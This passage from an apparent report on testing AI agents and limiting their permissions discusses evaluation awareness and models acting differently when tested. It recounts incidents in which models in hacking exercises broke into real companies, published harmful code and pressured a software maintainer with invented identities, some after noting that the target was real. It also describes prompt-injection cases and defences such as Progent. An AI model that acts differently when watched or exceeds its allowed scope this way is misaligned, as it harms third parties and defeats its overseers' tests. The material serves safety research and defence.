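| The model reasons about how its work will be checked | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The second copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". In other tests, models have rarely mentioned being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare. A rate from one benchmark is weak evidence about another, so testers need to measure recognition in their own test.

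### How much recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on behavior is less consistent. Some researchers edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove a remark that the situation is a test, then let the model continue. According to a summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that the edits had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal activity instead, and the effects varied in size and direction across models.

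A model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, and editing the reasoning does not remove that recognition. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated the reasoning so that no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in type hints between tests and real use was still 7.0 percent in the main model and 65.3 percent in a smaller replication with another model. The experiment shows that a tester cannot rule out the problem by searching the reasoning for the word "test", but it does not show that commercial models behave this way, because training had created the gap.

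Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, and found that the signal grew predictably with size across 15 models. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* disputes that such probes detect awareness. After partly controlling for format and genre, it found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. Even if that is correct, test results remain in doubt, because a model that reacts only to layout could still behave differently when a customer's complaint arrives in ordinary prose.

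This uncertainty has already affected safety assessments. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found a high level of evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

One possible remedy is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in a test as it did with real users. The retailer could not do this with a commercial model, because the developer does not give customers access to the model's internals.

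A realism filter, which needs no such access, uses a second model to look for signs that simulated material is artificial. The tester then rewrites or discards whatever that model flags. Williams and colleagues used a similar check to improve simulated tool results for coding agents. They showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulation for the real one in only 11.6 percent of pairs. When they gave the simulator more material to work from, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so a different model might detect signs that GPT-5.4 missed. A filter can also discard too much, since a fraudulent complaint may look artificial because it is unusual.

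### Replaying real conversations

Testers can take most of their material from real use instead of inventing it. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model. After release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method once after the release.

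The replays predicted fairly well which problems would become more or less common. Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. On the subset of these that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the replays were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before. The replays also looked much more like real use to the model, with all three of its awareness rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

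The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the replays' predictions with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. They were more useful for larger changes, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

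The worst error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

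That matters for agents, which work mostly through tool calls. The forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out business accounts, coding agents and chats with attached files. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI staff. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier work with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. This supports the simulator, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because it may call tools the old model never used. The earlier messages also still come from the old model. Li and colleagues found that which model originally wrote a conversation still affected how much it looked like a test, even after they regenerated its last nine messages.

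Replay, like any test with a limited number of runs, misses rare failures. In related work with 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI could reliably see only problems that occur in at least about 0.003 percent of conversations. OpenAI therefore still considers conventional tests better for rare but severe risks.

The retailer could replay last year's complaints, including those its staff handled before it had an agent. The complaints would reflect real customers' confusion, but those customers couldn't react to the agent's new replies. The retailer could test its forecast against real results only after deployment, by comparing it with a sample of actual refunds.

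### The breaches in tests run with Irregular

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The runs were hacking exercises in an environment provided by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this because of a misunderstanding between them.

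In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that remained available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in that run, the model wrote that publishing the code on the real internet would be wrong. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system's clock showed the year 2026. The third model, an internal research version, broke into another company's application but stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

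Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false statement about internet access explains much of what happened, especially in the Mythos 5 run, where the model mistook a real setting for a test and did something it had described as wrong. The statement explains less of what Opus 4.7 did, because that model continued after finding evidence against it. The six runs are not enough to calculate how often such behaviour occurs, because the published total of 141,006 runs does not show how many had both an open connection and a real target within reach.

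The two organizations that Anthropic had been able to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, disclosed later.

Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

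Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. Gemini entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* explains that one of them had the same name as the fictional target. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that the model apparently retrieved no information. According to ETV Bharat, Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time and that the company had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description of the checks is generous, since the model stopped only after it had entered systems outside the test.

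### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran seven models on two versions of a hacking exercise, for 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

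Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs, so about a fifth of its runs included at least one such action. That share is a poor guide to other settings. The runs influenced one another because some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left online. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although similar actions occurred in runs with complete instructions. AISI cannot yet say when the agents had reason to think the people they contacted were real.

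The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. No agent had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran code. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but still allowed the agents to reach systems outside AISI.

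### Realism and its price

Connecting a test to real services makes it more realistic, but it also exposes other people to the agent's mistakes. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for coding agents. It may be impossible to rebuild every outside system exactly, but an unreleased model that works on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

As a compromise, their tool simulator runs some commands in a copy of the code, imitates other results from past records and can consult read-only versions of network services. The retailer could similarly simulate refunds and emails while letting its agent read live order histories. Read access still carries some risk. The gaming company's agent caused the outage through queries alone, and a web search can send a customer's details to an outside company.

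Realistic test material can also make a leak more dangerous. Anthropic notes that hacking exercises often contain lifelike details, so a model can't tell from a convincing target that it has left the exercise. Testers can rely less on the model to notice the boundary as tests become more like real use. AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

### Isolation checks after the incidents

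AISI is adding network controls that limit what an agent can reach during a hacking exercise. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Before a test, staff will check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside vendors more rigorously. It acknowledged that either company could have reduced the risk by checking every internet route before the tests and watching the logs during them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and made organizational changes.

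Less is known about Irregular's changes. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said the company had altered its testing processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues, but neither statement includes details of how this was done. Anthropic and AISI both planned to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, review their cases.

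The retailer can make the simplest of these checks before its first test by running a small program inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside website, the live order system and the real payment service. The test starts only if all three attempts fail. The retailer should repeat the check whenever someone changes the network or the credentials. It should not rely on a written assurance that the environment is sealed, because Anthropic's models received the same assurance.

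## Learning narrower permissions from past use

Testing will not reveal every way the retailer's agent can go wrong. Neray therefore also proposes limiting the damage by taking away permissions the agent holds but does not use. Software can find these by comparing the agent's past requests with its policy, a method researchers call policy mining.

### The procedure

Every tool call passes through the policy gate, so the gate can record the agent, task, operation, resource and decision for each request. Software then groups the records by agent and task. This works only if the agent has its own identity, because requests made through an employee's account mix with the employee's own. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that an agent's identity is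 the first thing he wants to know about it.

For each group, the software compares the granted permissions, *G*, with those the agent has used, *U*. Any permission in *G* but not in *U* is a candidate for removal. Suppose the retailer's agent holds 20 permissions and has used six in 90 days, including those for reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. The other 14, including those for deleting customer records and changing prices, are candidates for removal.

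Before removing a permission, the software replays recorded requests against the proposed policy to see which ones the policy would have refused. *VEPA* (2026) uses replay in a system that keeps updating an agent's rules. A language model proposes each change, but ordinary code verifies it and replays earlier cases, because a change that fixes a new failure can break something the old rules handled correctly.

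The retailer can then edit the policy or add a more restrictive one on top. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022) adds a second policy, so a request goes through only if both policies allow it. Because the existing policy isn't edited, this introduces no errors into it, and the change can easily be reversed by removing the new policy.

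If the gate later refuses something the agent needs, a person restores that permission. Software can narrow access automatically but should not widen it automatically, because if repeated requests were enough to restore a permission, an attacker could restore it by injecting an instruction telling the agent to keep asking.

### Measuring the result

The unused share of an agent's permissions is

|*G* − *U*| / |*G*|,

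where *G* − *U* contains the permissions in *G* that are not in *U*. For the retailer's agent, this is 14/20, or 70 percent. The 96 percent in the study by Oso and Cyera is a figure of this kind.

Removing all 14 permissions brings the unused share to zero, even if the agent needs some of them next month. The retailer therefore also needs to measure the rate of wrongful refusals, which is the share of legitimate requests that the gate refuses. If the gate refuses 30 of the agent's 10,000 legitimate requests in the following month, the rate is 0.3 percent. The requests must come from after the recording period, because a policy that allows everything in the log will never refuse a request from that log.

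Neither figure measures how much a permission matters. An unused 5 percent might be the right to delete the customer database, and the 30 refused actions might all be refunds for a dangerous product.

### From Linux to cloud services

The method is much older than AI agents. On Linux, the security systems SELinux and AppArmor restrict which files and system functions a program can use. Both can log violations without blocking them while an administrator runs the program through its normal work. Companion tools then turn the log into proposed rules, which the administrator reviews before turning blocking on. A similar recording can also be used to create filters for system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system.

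A recording of past use misses anything the program did not do during the recording. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) criticizes policies inferred from request logs for this reason, and instead analyzes a program's source code to find the permissions it needs. This method is largely unavailable for an agent, because the model chooses its steps as it works.

Cloud providers apply the method to the accounts of people and programs. IAM Access Analyzer, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows when an account last used its permissions and can generate a narrower policy from recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the generated policy may be too strict and an administrator may need to loosen it.

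Google's equivalent examines 90 days of use by default, which administrators can shorten to 60 or 30. In Google Cloud's example, an administrator who does not know what a user needs gives her the editor role on a new project, which includes more than two thousand permissions. The recommender does not propose removing every permission she leaves unused, because it uses machine learning to predict which ones an account is likely to need later, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*. A person then reviews and applies the recommendation. Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations* notes that a recommendation never increases access, except for service agents, which are accounts that Google's own services use.

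### Evaluations on cloud logs

A mined policy that only lists the requests in the log will refuse any new file name. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that avoids this by keeping the structure of the original policy and narrowing only its values. In the paper's example, a teacher gives assistants access to everything in a course's storage. The log shows that the assistants read only files in the folder "fall", so the new rule allows reading any file in that folder, including files that do not exist yet.

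Let *R* be the recorded requests, *P* the original policy and *P*′ the new one. The tool looks for a *P*′ such that

*R* ⊆ Granted(*P*′) ⊆ Granted(*P*),

where Granted(*P*) is the set of requests that *P* allows. The new policy must allow everything in the log and nothing that the old one refused. Among the policies that meet this condition and keep the original structure, the tool picks the most restrictive.

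The researchers, who worked at AWS, tested the tool on 11 roles from four accounts that colleagues had volunteered. Each role had three months of logs with roughly 65,000 to 322,000 requests. The tool removed 50 to 99 percent of a role's permitted actions, and 76 percent on average. The largest role went from 726 actions to 20.

To check for wrongful refusals, the researchers built policies from only the first part of each log and counted how many requests in the whole log they would allow. Policies built from the first 5 percent of requests allowed everything for six of the 11 roles, and those built from the first half did so for all 11. For one role, a policy built from the first 10 percent of the log allowed only 62 percent of requests. The poor early results came from logs that began with unusual work, such as creating resources that the application later deleted.

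These results are good, but the test covered a single three-month period, so it could not show whether the policies would block an annual task. The roles also served applications or repetitive jobs, which are more predictable than an agent that receives a different complaint each time.

D'Antoni and colleagues also tried adding a rule that denied every action on a list of unused ones. Their first version looked for a common pattern in the actions' names. When the names came from different services and had nothing in common, the narrowest pattern that covered them all was "everything", so the tool proposed denying every request. Replaying old requests would have caught this mistake before it stopped any work. A more precise version reduced the permitted actions by 57 percent on average across six roles.

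People are harder to predict than programs. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) used 4.7 million log events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. It left out events generated by programs because those were so consistent that simple methods handled them well. Active users performed 66 different actions on average in the first month and 168 over the whole period, though the group of users changed. The retailer's agent is probably more predictable than these users but less predictable than an ordinary program.

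Sanders and Yue's method finds patterns in attributes such as the user, operation and resource. A setting determines how heavily it penalizes unnecessary permissions compared with missing ones. They trained the method on one period and tested it on the period immediately after, because mixing the dates at random would have hidden the effect of employees changing jobs. To score it, they plotted the share of used permissions it granted against the share of unused permissions it granted, then measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect method. Their method scored 0.9973, compared with 0.9269 for a simpler method that built roles from the permissions people had used. It also granted more of the needed permissions with 30 days of data than the simpler method did with 120.

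A policy can earn this high score and still make important errors. One test covered 510 million possible combinations of attributes, so granting even 0.1 percent of the unneeded ones would leave about half a million open. The scoring also gives more weight to frequent requests, so a policy can score well while refusing something rare and important. Longer recordings generally led to fewer wrongful refusals but more unnecessary access.

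### A trial with AI agents

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents built on GPT-4.1. The system records each agent's tool calls during a trial period and derives rules about the order of tools, the form of their inputs and properties such as length, processing time and hour of day. It checks every later tool call against these rules and can raise an alert or stop the agent.

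They tested a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each application, they learned the rules from 60 harmless inputs, then tested the rules on another 40 harmless inputs and 10 harmful or misleading ones.

| Test inputs across both applications | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80 | The rules wrongly refused 8 |
| Harmless, but the model made an error | 6 of the same 80 | The rules flagged all 6 |
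| Harmful or misleading | 20 | The rules missed 2 |

The model's errors included inventing the names of files it was supposed to summarize. Stopping such a run may be right, but the user still does not get the summary. In all, the rules interfered with 14 of the 80 harmless runs, or 17.5 percent. With only 20 harmful inputs, 2 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 1 to 32 percent. Several of the published examples are malformed email addresses or plain requests to run a command, which are easier to catch than an attack by someone who knows the rules.

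The rules also show how a learned policy can be both too strict and too loose. One policy let an agent read files only between 7:33 a.m. and 8:25 p.m., because all the recorded activity fell between those times. The paper presents this as normal working hours, but a similar rule might make a retailer's agent ignore complaints at 9 p.m. According to the paper, the same policy limits the agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern includes an alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders. Anyone checking a learned policy should test it with requests it ought to refuse as well as requests it ought to allow.

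### How long to watch

The length of the recording determines how many needed permissions look unnecessary. Suppose the retailer's agent occasionally has to cancel a shipment, and this need arises at random, once every 90 days on average. The probability that it does not arise in a recording of *w* days is

e^(−*w*/90).

A 30-day recording misses it 72 percent of the time, and a 90-day recording 37 percent. The retailer would have to record for about 270 days to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent.

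| Average time between needs | Missed in 30 days | Missed in 90 days | Missed in 180 days | Missed in 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | 0.2% | nearly 0% |
| 90 days | 72% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 365 days | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |

The risk grows with the number of rare permissions. If the agent needs ten of them, each independently and about once every 90 days, a 90-day recording will miss between three and four on average and has about a 1 percent chance of catching all ten. Sysdig's *Optimize GCP Role Entitlements*, documentation for a cloud security product, recommends waiting 90 days before reducing permissions. That wait is a reasonable minimum for common tasks but too short for rare ones.

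Scheduled tasks do not follow this formula. A randomly timed 90-day recording has about a one-in-four chance of including a stocktake that happens on one day each year, while a full year's recording always includes it. Because the retailer knows the date, it can list the permissions in advance, which is better than waiting for a recording to capture them.

Combining records also saves time. If ten copies of the agent do the same job and their needs arise independently, 30 days of recording gives 300 days of experience and misses the cancellation only 4 percent of the time. Grouping records by task produces narrower policies, but each group contains fewer records, so the recording period must be longer.

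### Oso's automated least privilege

Oso offered the method under the name Automated Least Privilege for Agents. In Oso's *AI Agent Security*, Neray described a product in development that would monitor agents, rate the risk of their actions and recommend responses. In November 2025, the sign-up page for the test version, *Automated Least Privilege for Agents*, listed responses including cutting permissions, isolating the agent and granting more access for a limited time. A person would apply each one with a click.

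By March 3, 2026, the documentation described more automation. The software recorded every authorization request and decision, and it displayed the resources an agent had used next to those it could use. It looked for unusual access and suggested reducing permissions or granting them temporarily. It could also slow requests from a suspicious agent, which might have kept the gaming company's monitoring system running. Oso wrote that the software could enforce restrictions automatically, but did not explain on that page when it would do this without a person's approval. The product was in private beta, and customers had to meet the chief executive to get access.

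Oso's later descriptions are harder to match to that product. In April, Oso claimed to grant the minimum access for each tool call, based on the user, the context and the apparent intent. By June, Oso for Agents was open for sign-up, and Oso described monitoring, alerts and rules such as a ban on all delete operations. A customer can write that rule without any record of past use. Another Oso page from that month offered to show who had access to what and recommend reductions. Oso's *AI Agent Security & Authorization*, a company summary from August, still lists enforcing least privilege among its functions. It is unclear whether automatic tightening based on past use left private beta before Tiny bought Oso's assets in October.

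Neray acknowledged in *AI Agent Security* that AI agents were not yet reliable enough to control authorization, so fixed rules had to do it. In his February manifesto, he proposed using AI to search access logs and suggest cuts, then adjusting permissions during each session because the first attempt "will have gaps". Oso gives no rate of wrongful refusals there to show how large those gaps are.

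### Tools that recommend and tools that enforce

An agent with its own cloud account can already use the general tools, which treat it like any other account. Besides the AWS and Google services, Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes a product that marks permissions to keep or remove and generates a new policy for an administrator to download. These tools cover cloud permissions, so they will not detect that the retailer's agent never refunds more than 90 dollars unless the refund limit is part of a cloud policy.

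StrongDM's *Agent Security Charter* describes Leash, the access control company's product for agents. Leash can record an agent's behaviour, enforce rules on it, and shadow it, which usually means logging what a rule would have blocked without blocking it. Leash intercepts file operations, programs and network connections in the operating system and also checks web traffic, so it could supply both the records and the enforcement that policy mining needs.

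| Tool | Built for agents | Role of past use | How limits take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | No | Generates a narrower policy | An administrator adjusts and applies it |
| Google's role recommendations | No | Recommends a smaller role | A person reviews and applies it |
| Palo Alto Networks' tool | No | Recommends removals and generates a policy | An administrator downloads and applies it |
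| AgentGuardian (research) | Yes | Derives rules from a trial period | The software enforces them |
| Oso's private beta, March 2026 | Yes | Recommends reductions and temporary grants | A person applies them, or the software enforces them |
| StrongDM's Leash | Yes | Records behaviour | The software enforces policies |

### When past use is a poor guide

The log may already contain misuse. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that it contains no malicious requests, and Abaev and colleagues assume the same of their trial period. If the retailer's agent has already obeyed a customer's instruction to refund a year of orders, the software will treat that as normal use. A policy that bases its limits on the largest recorded value is especially vulnerable, because one bad refund raises the limit for every later one. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them.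 The retailer would need the review, because leaving out all rare inputs would also exclude legitimate work.

An agent may also use more access than it needs even when no one is attacking it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with different privileges. Six of the 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in more than 30 percent of cases. If the retailer's agent opens the full customer database to look up one address, the log will record that use, and the software will keep the permission. The retailer can find such cases by removing the broader tool in a simulation and checking whether the agent still finishes the task.

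The agent's work can change too. The retailer might add a warehouse, change its returns policy or switch to a new model that solves the same problem with different tools. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with a smaller model, errors on harmless inputs rose from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for the support agent. They report that smaller models' planning errors carried over into the logs and produced worse policies. The retailer should review the policy after each such change, and keep the old limits on the most dangerous actions while it collects new records.

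Emergency permissions are the hardest to judge because nobody expects to use them. Scott argues that an agent should not keep broad access just because it might need it again. That is convincing for an agent that answers complaints, but less so for one that restores failed systems at night. For the second agent, the retailer could keep the permission inactive and let an on-call employee turn it on for an hour. This adds a delay, which is acceptable only if the employee can be reached.

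Wrongly refusing an action can also undo the tightening. If an agent stops working during a busy week, the quickest fix is to restore all its old access, and whoever does so may never revisit the decision. The evidence for this is anecdotal. Neray describes an employee who needed one function, received full administrator rights and still had them five years later. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an opinion article from a vendor, describes agents that keep their original access when a pilot project goes into production. It recommends that every agent have a named owner and an expiry date. An expiry date on restored access would also help, because someone would have to decide after the busy week whether the agent still needs it.

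### Removing access in stages

The retailer can reduce the harm from mistakes by removing permissions gradually. For the first month, the gate logs calls that the new policy would refuse but lets them through. For the next month, it holds such calls until a member of staff approves them. After that, it refuses them and reports the missing permission to the agent's owner, who can restore just that permission for a limited time.

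How long the retailer waits before removing an unused permission should depend on how much harm the permission could do. The right to delete customer records can do great harm during the wait, so it should require approval from the first day, while an unused right to read the shop's opening hours can stay for a year at little risk.

Human review works only if reviewers have time to think. In a survey of 800 IT leaders cited in the ITPro article, a quarter of organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40 percent six months earlier. Reviewing a policy change takes less effort than reviewing every action, because one decision covers many later calls. The reviewer should see how often the agent used the permission, how long the recording lasted and what damage the permission could allow. Reviewers who see only a list of 14 unused permissions and a button to remove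 them all are more likely to click it without thinking.

Even a careful review of unused permissions would not remove the agent's access to the refund tool, because the agent uses it every day. Preventing excessive refunds requires a limit that depends on each complaint.

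## Limiting permissions to the task and the step

In three months, the retailer's agent may read thousands of customers' histories and refund thousands of orders. A policy mined from its logs has to allow all of this, but each complaint concerns one customer and usually one order. The agent therefore has far more access than it needs for each complaint, including the one that contains an injected instruction.

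*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes the same problem for a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common kind of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository alone. The next request may need a different set, as in the earlier GitLab example, so the permissions have to change with the task.

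### One refund from request to expiry

Suppose a customer logs in, selects order 4417, a $40 lamp, and reports that it arrived broken. Before the agent reads her message, the runtime creates a task record with her account, the order number and the price. It takes these from the login and the order database, because a customer could write any order number in a message.

Oso's rule for deriving permissions is that the effective permission is the intersection of what the agent may do, what the user may do and what the task needs:

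*E* = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*.

Here *A* might let the agent refund any order up to 200 dollars. *U* covers the customer's own orders, since she cannot claim a refund on anyone else's, and *T* covers order 4417 up to its price. The agent can therefore refund up to 40 dollars on that order and nothing on any other. The whole policy for the complaint could look like this:

| Tool | Permitted arguments | Permission ends |
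|---|---|---|
| Read customer history | This customer's account | When the complaint closes |
| Issue refund | Order 4417, at most 40 dollars | After one successful refund |
| Send email | The address on the account | When the complaint closes |
| Write to the support queue | This complaint | After one ticket |

The policy gate compares every tool call with these limits. If the message also contains an instruction to refund the past year's orders and email the purchase history to a new address, the agent may attempt both. The gate blocks both because the order numbers and email address don't match the permitted ones, so it doesn't have to identify the instruction as an attack.

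The last column matters because an agent can keep a permission after the work that justified it ends. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures this leftover access, treats the authorization of each call and least privilege over time as separate properties. If a refund permission outlasts the complaint it was granted for, an attacker can use it by injecting an instruction later in the same session. A permission can also expire too soon. If a refund needs staff approval and gets it the next morning, a one-hour limit will block a legitimate payment.

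The policy cannot check whether the lamp is broken. A customer who lies about it can still get a 40-dollar refund, because the task allows it.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a similar structure for agents inside companies. It combines a ceiling on the permissions for the agent's role, a classifier that identifies the current task, and a list of permissions the agent may never hold together. The ceiling and the list would still limit the damage if the classifier chose the wrong task.

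### Progent: rules that change during the run

The retailer's developers can write one refund policy and fill in the order number each time. But a general office assistant receives requests that nobody anticipated, so it needs a new policy for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these policies and ordinary code to check them.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the gate refuses any call that no rule allows. After a refusal, the system can end the run, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

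In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The gate blocks the forwarding because no rule allows the agent to send email.

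The policy model is a weak point, because it reads the same emails as the agent. Shi and colleagues reduce its exposure by first having it decide whether a tool call could require a policy change at all, before it sees the result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy, *P*′. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then checks whether

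Granted(*P*′) ⊆ Granted(*P*),

as D'Antoni and colleagues required of their narrowed cloud policies. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If it finds none, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it only replaces one permitted recipient with another.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model.

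| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated policy, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated policy, a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatically denying every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than automatically approving them. With automatic approval, task completion stayed close to its level without a defence, so the policies rarely stopped the agent from finishing. Task completion measures wrongful refusals only indirectly, because an agent may find another route after a refusal. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

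The main result provides little evidence about the solver. Every expansion was approved, so the solver's check could not block anything, and the 1.0 percent reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The researchers chose this setting to represent a careless user. The 0 percent is biased in the opposite direction, because they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

They also found that only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so approving them would take little effort. However, AgentDojo's tasks rarely require the agent to change its plan. In less predictable work, the policy would probably have to expand more often.

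*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool result may lead Progent to loosen its policy. This appears to concern an earlier version of Progent. In the current version, such text can cause a request for more access, but the request takes effect only if the approver accepts it. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the policy model, including planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools. Attack success rose only marginally, even when every request for more access was approved.

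An attacker could also exploit automatic narrowing. Suppose the policy briefly allows Slack messages to anyone. Planted text could cause the model to narrow the rule to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it permits no new calls. The agent could then message the attacker but not the intended recipient. A refund rule that allows any order until the agent has found the right one would have the same weakness. Policies should therefore restrict arguments from the start where possible.

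### MiniScope: permissions taken from the services

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses OAuth scopes, the permission groups that services such as Gmail already publish, instead of having a language model write the policy. Each scope allows an application to make a particular set of requests. If one scope allows everything that another does, MiniScope places the first above the second in a hierarchy.

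The agent first submits a plan of the tool calls it expects to make. MiniScope then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵥ be the cost of that scope. It minimizes

Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. By default, the cost is the number of different requests a scope allows. If a plan needs to read an order and refund it, a reading scope with four requests and a refund scope with three cost 7 together, which is less than a general order-management scope with 12.

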